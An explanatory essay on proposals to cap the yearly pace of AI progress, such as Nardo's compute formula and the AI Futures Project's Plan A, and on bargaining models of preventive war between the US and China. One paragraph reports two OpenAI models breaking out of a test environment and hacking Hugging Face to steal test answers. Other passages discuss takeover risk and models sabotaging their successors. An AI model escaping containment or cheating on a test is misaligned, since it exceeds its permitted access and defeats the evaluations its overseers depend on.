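# Limiting the speed of AI progress so that rivals can keep renegotiating

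## How fast AI is growing and why speed matters between rivals

A limit on the speed of AI progress is a rule that lets artificial intelligence advance by no more than a set amount each year. Researchers have proposed several such rules since 2023, and since 2026 writers on the subject have used "pacing" to mean deliberate control over when more capable AI systems arrive. Some proposals concern rival states, above all the United States and China. In the simplest version, both governments would accept the same yearly limit. AI would keep improving, but the balance of power between them would change so little each year that they could adjust an existing agreement instead of abandoning it. Whether this would work depends partly on how fast AI is advancing without a limit and partly on an old problem in the study of war, which arises when one side expects to grow weaker.

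### What makes AI systems more capable

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its output fits a large body of examples or scores well on practice tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because the totals are enormous, people in the field use orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, and two are a hundredfold increase. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year is about 58 percent a year, or one OOM in five years.

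AI models have consistently improved with more training compute, more data and better methods. Methods that give the same capability with less compute are usually called algorithmic progress. If a new method reaches a given level with a tenth of the compute, adopting it has the same effect as keeping the old method and using ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) treats compute and methods as factors to be multiplied. Researchers call the product, training compute times the gain in efficiency, "effective compute". A laboratory that trains with five times last year's compute and needs only a tenth as much for each result has raised its effective compute fiftyfold.

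The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because much of the gain seems to come from better training data, including material written by other AI models. Compute and methods are also less separate than multiplying them implies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments the Epoch AI essay discusses, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for much larger models, some of the measured progress in methods comes from bigger training runs, so a limit on compute would slow that progress too. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models (the most capable of their time) extrapolate across five further orders of magnitude.

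Running trained models, called inference, also takes compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation built by Epoch AI, uses the amounts of training and inference compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can perform and the number of "digital workers" available to perform them. Their number matters as well as their quality when comparing states, because a government with the better model but few chips to run it on may benefit less than a rival with a slightly worse model and many more chips.

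### Growth rates in late 2026

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, which together give the roughly fivefold growth in compute.

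The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year (0.4 OOMs) since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times over the same year.

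Training runs have grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips. This was possible because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, the leading developers held only part of the world's AI compute and could increase their share. Within a few years they may hold so much of it that growth in their training runs slows towards the pace of chip production. The uncapped growth rate, which is the baseline for judging a limit, is therefore not constant, although Epoch AI's dashboard describes present trends as likely to continue through 2030.

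Nobody can observe the efficiency of methods as directly as compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a little under threefold progress a year. The February 2026 Epoch AI essay gives a higher guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that interval implies that effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 250 a year. The essay also notes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so efficiency may well be the larger factor.

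A capability index comes at the question from the other end, by scoring the finished models. It combines many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their systems, into a single number. Individual benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with a technique from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. A statistical fit gives every benchmark a difficulty and a slope and every model a capability, so that

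expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The units of capability are arbitrary, and only the differences between capability scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the top score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models of the earlier type had gained 6 points a year. The effect of a 14-point gain varies by test. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, raising a model's expected score from 20 percent to 80 percent takes about 13 points, or a year's progress at most. On WeirdML, a set of unusual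 machine-learning tasks, the same improvement takes about 35 points, or two and a half years. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that ratio still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means that models can complete tasks about seven times as long each year, so linear growth on the index can accompany exponential growth in something that governments care about.

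### Rate cap, level cap and halt

A rate cap limits how much a quantity such as training compute or measured capability can grow each year. A level cap sets a ceiling that stays fixed unless the parties change it. A halt stops frontier development, either temporarily or indefinitely.

Suppose two governments reach an agreement in a year when the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP. A rate cap of 58 percent a year would allow runs of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP the next year and 10^28 after five years. A level cap set at the starting point would let developers keep training new models indefinitely, but with no more than 10^27 FLOP each. A halt would stop them from training any new frontier models.

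| Rule for training compute | Growth per year | Largest run after five years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, trend since 2020 | 5 times | about 3,100 times |
| No limit, somewhat slower growth | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
| Rate cap of 0.2 OOMs | 1.58 times | 10 times |
| Level cap | none | unchanged |
| Halt | none | no new frontier runs |

The table counts only compute. If methods kept improving threefold a year under the level cap, effective compute would still rise more than 240-fold in five years, and models would keep getting better. Methods depend on scale, which suggests that progress would be slower than that, but nobody knows by how much. Anyone who drafts a limit has to decide whether to restrict an input or the capability itself, and each choice has defects.

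### Why a fast change is hard to bargain over

Observers usually measure one country's lead over another in months. In Epoch AI's data, the highest-scoring Chinese model of July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157. An OpenAI model had passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier, and by July the best American model was about five points ahead. The real gap may be wider, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers tune such models more heavily to the benchmarks.

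The advantage of a four-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute rises fiftyfold a year, a country four months behind has about a quarter of the leader's. If it rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the follower has 86 percent. Progress could be much faster in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Five orders of magnitude of progress in one year would turn a four-month lead into an advantage of nearly fifty to one. According to the Epoch AI essay, automated research is unlikely to bring progress on that scale, but there is about a 15 percent chance that it would. These figures assume that the delay stays at four months, but slower progress at the front could make the leader easier to catch.

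Gaps of this kind matter to governments if they lead to a power shift, a change in what each rival could secure by force or coercion if bargaining failed. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) asks why rivals sometimes fail to reach it. One familiar answer is that each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Powell focuses more on wars that break out even though both sides have all the information they need.

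If one of two states will be much stronger next year, it can promise to keep respecting today's terms, and it may be sincere. But next year it will be able to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. If the other state foresees this and expects to lose enough, it may do better to fight now, while it still has a fair chance, than to accept whatever terms it will get later. This is called a preventive attack. The underlying commitment problem is that the state growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour a deal later, so the deal fails even though both sides prefer it to conflict. Better information does not solve this, because an accurate forecast of decline is what gives the declining state a reason to attack.

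Powell finds the same mechanism in several types of war. In each, "large, rapid shifts" in power can make bargaining collapse. In one type, states bargain over something that will affect their later bargaining power, as the European powers did over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. A government that gives up chips or accepts a limit on its models is in a similar position, because the concession may leave it weaker in the next round of bargaining.

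*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this worry to the United States and China. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might develop slowly enough for states to adapt. An intelligence explosion could instead bring it very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other side can no longer resist or bargain effectively. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what Washington could promise its rivals before that point and finds the ordinary ways of backing a promise weak. A country may stand to gain much more from breaking its word than it would lose in reputation. A financial forfeit that would be painful today might be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. The officials who made the promise may also have left, or may want different things once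 they have the power to take them.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will shift power so far. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, because a state would first have to make nuclear retaliation bearable. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Estimates of the risk of preventive war over AI also differ widely. The problem remains, though, because a government that wrongly expects to be helpless next year has the same motive to act as one that is right. Such mistakes are also easier to make with AI, which is much harder to count than missiles.

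A smaller yearly change might ease the problem. A government that expects to be only slightly weaker next year has little to gain from an attack that would badly hurt it now, and next year it will still be strong enough to refuse bad terms and ask for better ones. The promises it relies on need to hold only until the next revision, and the stronger side would gain less by breaking them early. Patell and Guest similarly argue that rivals who think an American advantage would be temporary need assurances that last only until the situation changes. This assumes that small steps in compute or test scores mean small steps in power, which may be false if a capability such as finding hidden submarines arrives all at once.

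Small losses also add up. Training compute grows a thousandfold in five years if it quadruples each year, and in fifteen years if it grows 58 percent a year. A state that loses a little ground in each of those fifteen years could end up as weak as a fast race would have left it, even though it agreed to every step. The case for a rate cap therefore depends on whether the two sides could use the ten extra years to preserve room to bargain, or whether the cap would only delay the same loss.

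## Proposed limits on the speed of AI progress

### Two suggestions from 2023

The idea of a yearly limit goes back at least to May 2023, when three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short statement called *Governance of superintelligence*. It described two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year", with a new international organisation to back the agreement. Their reasons were safety and the smooth integration of the new systems into society. They did not mention rivalry between states.

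Altman and his co-authors gave no figure for their proposed limit on the growth of AI capability, and did not define capability. They also wanted an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect every project above a certain threshold, and thought that tracking compute and energy use could do much to make this practical. But an inspectorate that tracked only compute and energy would miss the gains from better methods, so it could not tell whether developers were keeping to a limit on capability. Altman and his co-authors also considered stopping the development of superintelligence altogether, but rejected this because they thought it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

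Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, proposed an actual number in the same year: all nations, organisations and individuals should keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOMs a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo took the figure from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. The model was the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, which gave governments and companies a common goal before they had settled how to reach it. Nardo deliberately left the official measure open but offered a working one, the total FLOP that a developer uses to train a model from scratch. In year Y, every model would have to satisfy

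log10(training FLOP) < 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

The limit for 2022 is 10^24 FLOP. For 2026 the exponent is 24 + 0.2 × 4 = 24.8, so the largest permitted run is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2032 and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2050.

Developers had already exceeded this limit when Nardo proposed it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The formula would not allow a run of that size until 2029. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, among the largest public estimates for any run. That is about eighty times the limit for 2026, and the formula would not allow it until 2036. The biggest runs of late 2026 have probably used more, but developers seldom disclose the figures. If runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's size, they would pass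 Nardo's limit for 2050 in late 2029.

A government that adopted the formula as written would therefore halt frontier training for about ten years. It could avoid this by keeping the slope but starting the line at the size of the largest current runs. The starting point also affects who gains. Under the original line, OpenAI would have kept GPT-4, while companies that had not yet trained such a model would have had to wait until 2029 to train one.

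The proposed limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year would let compute double every 18 months. That is slightly faster than the traditional pace of computer hardware and close to the growth of machine learning before the boom that began in 2012. Early readers of the proposal pointed out that a limit on compute doesn't restrict improvements in methods. Some suggested adjusting the limit using a basket of benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to track inflation. If models improved faster than expected from the growth in compute, the permitted growth would shrink.

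### Plan A: a ceiling that two governments raise together

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published a much more detailed proposal. *AI 2040* tells a year-by-year story up to 2040, with supplements on how each part would work. The group presents the central scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

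The deal follows an American presidential election in 2028 in which AI is the main issue. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, and inspectors from each side check the other's data centres. All training of new models then pauses, though customers can still use existing ones. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) describes a long negotiation at this point, after which training resumes under common rules. The main rule requires companies to publish their research and training methods. They keep the finished models' weights (the internal numbers that make a model work) private, because anyone running a secret project could use them.

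Under Plan A, companies would train more powerful systems from the early 2030s, beneath a ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise this ceiling by the same amount at the same time, according to Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Existing companies would still build and sell the models, and people everywhere could use them. Plan A has no equivalent of Nardo's formula. The two governments would move as fast as they could without compromising on safety, so the speed would depend on what researchers learned about controlling each new generation. The governments would also try to make larger training runs the main source of improvement, because new methods are information and spread easily, while a large training run needs a building full of chips.

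The AI Futures Project raises the ceiling because it does not expect the deal to last forever. As Alexander explains, the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran much less. Hidden chips could also eventually support a dangerous secret project, and cheaper hardware would make such projects easier. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the Plan A team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50 percent. On this view, the two countries should use the time they have under the deal to build AI systems that can help solve the safety problems.

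In the scenario, as AI systems become able to run factories, governments also limit the physical economy. They confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and let the production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies need tradable permits to produce within the cap. The American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

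A cap of fourfold growth a year would be loose. Chip sales are multiplying by about 2.5 each year, so the cap would not slow chip production. For robots, fourfold growth means doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the most comparable cases imply doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types, so the cap would limit only the fastest. Epoch AI also estimates that a shortage of precision gears limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about thirty times current output. The scenario has 80 million robots, which need not all be humanoid, so its growth rule must depend heavily on machines building other machines.

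Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, has instead given a figure of one doubling a year in interviews. He appears to have been referring to the whole economy, whereas the fourfold cap covers robots and computing hardware. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Ordinary growth is a few percent a year, so people living through this slowdown would still see faster economic change than anyone in history.

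In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the ceiling. By then AI systems match or exceed top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, and they are cheaper and faster. The AI Futures Project chooses this level because it thinks guards, monitoring and secure data centres could contain such systems even if some had harmful goals, but could not contain superintelligence. Very large numbers of these expert-level systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If they fail, the pause can continue. In the scenario they succeed, and in 2040 people allow superintelligence to be built.

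Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that Plan A was a gradual, controlled scale-up with pauses at important points, quite different from waiting until 2040 and then going as fast as possible. The plan starts with a halt, followed by a moving ceiling. This ceiling is a level cap because the parties keep revising it and don't fix in advance how much it will rise each year. The fourfold limit on robots and computing hardware is a rate cap, and the pause in the mid-2030s is another level cap. A government could accept some of these parts and refuse others. The AI Futures Project itself puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 percent.

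### Limits on research inside AI companies

Kokotajlo also said that he might have begun the scenario with serious regulation inside the United States. He now thinks that the US government would find this easier than a treaty and that a working domestic system would make a deal with China more likely. Two sets of proposals for domestic regulation, both from the summer of 2026, would restrict the computing power that companies use for research and development (R&D), where AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

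A June 2026 proposal would set a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for R&D and impose a tax below the cap that rises with the amount used. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would make evasion harder. The cap addresses dangers that could appear suddenly, such as AI systems that escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. The tax addresses harms that grow more gradually, where society mainly needs time to adapt. If the main concern were mass unemployment, the government would instead tax the use of very capable models, because slowing research would not protect jobs that existing models can already do.

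The cap on R&D compute is a level cap in form, but it would affect the speed of progress differently from a ceiling on training runs. Researchers could keep discovering better methods and building better models, but they would run fewer experiments each year. The proposal would also let governments tighten or loosen the rules as evidence came in, so that AI progress was slowest at the capability levels where extra time reduced risk the most. Its author is not sure that a slowdown is desirable now or ever will be, but wants governments to have a good instrument ready in case they need one.

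The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August 2026, after about a week of work. The group calls the ideas tentative and less developed than Plan A. The simplest measure in the paper is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

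A longer-lasting rule would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish. At most 5 percent would remain for making models more capable. Companies would keep most of their revenue because they earn it by serving customers. Auditors with employee-level access would check the figures. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and training on their customers' data, since they could otherwise use the compute reserved for customers to prepare the next model.

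Companies would have to publish what they do with the safety share because regulators would struggle to separate safety research from research that improves capability. Much work does both, and the companies know far more about it than any outsider. Publication gives a company little reason to misuse the share, since it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the results. However, a company that fears exposing its best methods may run its safety experiments on less relevant systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5 percent, allow some redactions and raise the share only if the arrangement worked. Officials would watch a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and change the percentages if models improved too quickly.

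Another possible rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, such a model would be about ten points behind the newest one. In an intelligence explosion, the nine-month gap would be far larger, so the rule would restrict companies most when progress was fastest. Sceptics who do not expect an explosion could easily accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress very little. It would also put new models into public use before companies used them for their own research, and delay the point at which a model was capable enough to sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with practice. The group recommends adopting either this rule or the compute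 shares, but not both.

It does not regard either as the best long-term system. It argues that a rule holding research to a constant share of compute would gain most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when extra time is least useful. In its rough example, companies at full speed would need 18 months to get from automated programming to systems that outperform top human experts, and two more months to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo guesses that a tenfold cut in compute would make research about three times slower. If that applied throughout, the first stage would take 54 months and the second six. The rule would therefore add three years before AI outperformed top experts but only four months afterwards, when the danger is greatest and AI systems could help most with safety.

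The extra time early on may be worth more if Chinese companies or government hackers can easily steal American models, because keeping those models less capable for longer leaves less to steal. The objection is also weaker if regulators actually adjust the percentages as capabilities rise. But they would have to tighten the limits in the last few months, when the models were changing fastest and companies had the most to gain from delaying the tighter limits.

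The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1 percent a month. It could do so by slowing down, choosing a safer design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one that had misbehaved. It could move quickly where the evidence of safety was strong.

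The 1 percent comes from an illustrative calculation. The group supposes a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed, which regulation could cut to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 percent a month, the combined risk would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. A slower transition would last longer than that, so it would need a lower monthly limit. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It concedes that the estimates would be subjective, that companies would press assessors for lower ones, and that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute leaves much less room for such abuse.

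Chinese competition could undermine all these measures. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and methods. Domestic rules could therefore gain about a year at most, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin once AI can fully automate programming, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all support moderate trials now.

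### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The August proposals responded to an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It calls on the American government to support an international effort to develop them, with particular concern for AI systems that design their own successors.

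The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, or propose a growth rate, a ceiling or a date. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to were worried about the way the technology was advancing, but wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause. A company cannot easily slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would gain ground. A neutral system could apply the same rules to every company and confirm that each was following them.

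The letter appeared shortly after two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI said it had deactivated the more capable of the two, an internal research prototype, and restricted access to it. In its safety policy, OpenAI pledges to pause development if a system reaches the "critical" level of risk, until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have met that standard, but when Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI had not said whether it agreed.

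Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter, which he found very encouraging. But the letter asks for less than the yearly limit on frontier capability that Altman and his colleagues described in 2023 as one of two ways developers could coordinate. By 2026, OpenAI had promised to stop if its systems became dangerous enough, and some of its senior staff had called for tools that might one day make a common limit possible.

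### Which proposals are about rival states

Most of these proposals are safety measures. Their supporters want time to make AI systems controllable or for society to adjust, and treat competition between states mainly as an obstacle.

| Proposal | What it limits | By how much | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI statement, 2023 | Frontier capability | An unspecified rate per year | Safety and smooth integration into society |
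| Nardo's target, 2023 | Training compute per model | 0.2 OOMs a year until 2050 | A shared goal for slowing AI |
| Research-compute cap, June 2026 | Companies' R&D compute | A hard cap, with a rising tax below it | Preventing catastrophe and gaining time to adapt |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Capability, then also robots and computing hardware | A ceiling raised jointly; fourfold growth a year | Keeping control of AI, with power between states a further aim |
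| US pacing options, August 2026 | Research compute, research tools or risk | Fixed shares, a nine-month delay or a monthly risk limit | Reducing existential risk |

Only Plan A treats relations between rivals as a goal in their own right, and they are not its first priority. Kokotajlo ranks loss of control as the most serious problem, the concentration of power in a few hands second and a world war third. He fears that the balance of power would shift sharply towards whichever country reached superintelligence first, and that others might fight to prevent it. Several of Plan A's rules address this danger. Neither country may raise the ceiling without the other, and published methods help companies elsewhere catch up.

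The limit on robots and computing hardware has the clearest connection to bargaining. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. The American economy would grow 25 percent a year relative to China's, so after ten years the ratio between them would be about nine times what it was at the start. China could not safely ignore this change even if every AI system involved were perfectly obedient. Plan A has a separate limit on growth because a rule that made AI safe would not prevent such a change.

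The August proposals include a weaker form of bargaining. The American government would first choose a level of risk assuming China did nothing, then lower it if China adopted similar rules and raise it if China sped up. This would let the two countries influence each other without signing anything, but each would have to judge the other's conduct from outside. The AI Futures Project includes the adjustment to keep the risk as low as competition permits, not to keep the balance of power stable.

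*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticises Plan A for describing in detail how the American and Chinese governments could observe and punish each other, but not how they would decide what to permit or revise their limits. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. According to the critique, governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without a better procedure than this, and neither would accept a procedure that favoured the other.

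One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design if offered one. He argued that open research and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. That may be true for a dispute over a single technique, but a ceiling that rises throughout the early 2030s would require many such decisions, and Plan A leaves the size of each increase for the two governments to negotiate at the time.

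## The case that small steps keep agreements renegotiable

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments negotiate each rise in the ceiling, so they would need some idea of how large a change their agreement could survive. Bargaining theory makes that question precise. It also shows that speed can matter apart from the level of AI that both sides eventually reach.

### Two states and a shifting balance

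Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, such as the income from a disputed territory. Either can go to war instead. One state is growing stronger and would win a war today with probability p. The winner would take the whole benefit from then on, but war would permanently destroy a share d of it. Next year the rising state's chance of winning will be p + Δ, where Δ is the year's power shift. Both states value a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff now. Both know all these numbers, so misjudgement could not cause a war.

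A benefit of 1 every year is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p and can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If it keeps the peace this year, the rising state will be able to fight next year and expect (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Seen from today, that is worth δ times as much, and the rising state will not honour a deal that gives it less. When the two amounts add up to more than the total benefit, no division can satisfy both sides. Multiplying everything by 1 − δ gives the condition for war:

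(1 − p)(1 − d) + δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1.

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) proves the general result behind this condition and applies it to coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. In Powell's own model of preventive war, fighting subtracts a fixed amount from each side's payoff instead of destroying a share of the benefit, but the reasoning is the same. The rising state would like to avoid war by making concessions to its rival, but it cannot concede enough at once. Even if it gave up the whole benefit this year, its rival would need further concessions in later years, when the rising state will be strong enough to refuse them.

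### A fast shift and a slow one

Let p = 0.3, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, which makes the benefit worth 20 in total. The declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 20 = 12.6 from attacking now.

If the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7, it can secure 12.6 next year, leaving 7.4 for the declining state. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state can count on at most 1 + 0.95 × 7.4 = 8.0 from peace, so it does better to attack. The left side of the condition is 1.23, and no deal holds.

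If the shift is only 0.04, the rising state can secure 6.1 next year, which leaves 13.9. The declining state can now get as much as 14.2 from peace, more than the 12.6 it could expect from war. The left side of the condition for war is 0.92, so a shift of this size does not meet it. With these values of p, d and δ, the largest yearly shift that still allows a deal is about 0.13.

In the slow case, war is at first worth the equivalent of 0.63 a year to the declining state and 0.27 to the rising one, so both prefer a split of 65 to 35 to war. After three yearly shifts of 0.04, war would be worth 0.38 a year to the rising state, which would no longer accept 0.35. But war would then be worth only 0.52 to the declining state, so they could renegotiate a split of 60 to 40 that both would prefer to war. This compares each split only with a war in the same year. The declining state may also look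 further ahead, and Krainin (2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts can cause war too.

The limit of 0.13 depends heavily on how destructive a war would be, because the two sides avoid that destruction by agreeing.

| Share of the benefit that war destroys | Largest one-year shift a deal can cover (p = 0.3, δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.07 |
| 10 percent | 0.13 |
| 20 percent | 0.28 |
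| 30 percent | 0.47 |
| 40 percent | any shift |

A full nuclear war would belong in the bottom row. Even a rival's jump to certain victory would not make it worth starting. But governments seldom choose between peace and certain ruin. A strike on a rival's data centres that had a one-in-ten chance of ending in mutual destruction, and otherwise did little damage, would have an expected d of about 0.1. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think that states might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if they could see an intelligence explosion under way. But they also note that an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme, and that leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction.

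The model's limit applies to the shift in power between one round of bargaining and the next. A shift of 0.2 in a year would be too large for governments that revise their agreement annually. If they met every six months and power shifted evenly, each shift would be 0.1, just within the limit of about 0.12 for that interval. Faster diplomacy could therefore partly substitute for slower AI progress. But diplomacy can only go so fast, because officials have to study new systems, settle what inspectors may see and win support at home. A rate cap would bring AI progress closer to the speed at which governments can do this.

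### From capabilities to chances of victory

Powell doubted that differences in economic growth shift military power fast enough to cause war through this mechanism, though he found it extremely hard to identify plausible values for such a simple model. If he was right, a rate cap would matter most where AI threatened to shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth does.

Historical figures help only a little in choosing values for p and Δ, because they record what countries possessed, not their chances of victory. Scholars usually estimate relative power from proxies, most famously the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines population, energy use, iron and steel output, and military spending and personnel. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, predicted how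 military disputes ended barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a much better predictor from the same data, which shows that the data contain useful information but the simple ratio uses it poorly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still describes attempts to measure national power as full of methodological difficulties.

Nobody has an accepted way to convert growth in AI compute or test scores into p. For illustration, suppose that p equals the rising state's share of the two countries' combined compute, that this share is now 30 percent, and that the other country's compute does not grow. If the rising state's compute grew fivefold in a year, p would rise to 0.68. That shift of 0.38 exceeds the limit of 0.13, so no deal could cover it. If the rising state's growth were capped at 58 percent a year, p would rise to 0.40, and the shift of 0.10 would be within the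 limit.

Suppose instead that an advantage in compute matters more, and the odds of victory depend on the square of the ratio of the two countries' compute. The same 58 percent growth would then raise p from 0.30 to 0.52. A cap that looked safe under the first formula would permit a shift of 0.22, and the deal would fail. If both countries' compute grew at the same rate, p would not change under either formula. There is no evidence that either formula is right, so although the model can support the claim that smaller shifts are easier to bargain over, a negotiator cannot use it to determine whether 58 percent a year is slow enough.

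### Bargaining over power itself

So far we have assumed that neither state can change Δ. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not simply agree to gain less power if its growth is about to provoke a war that both sides want to avoid. Governments do bargain over weapons, troop positions and territory, all of which affect who would win a war.

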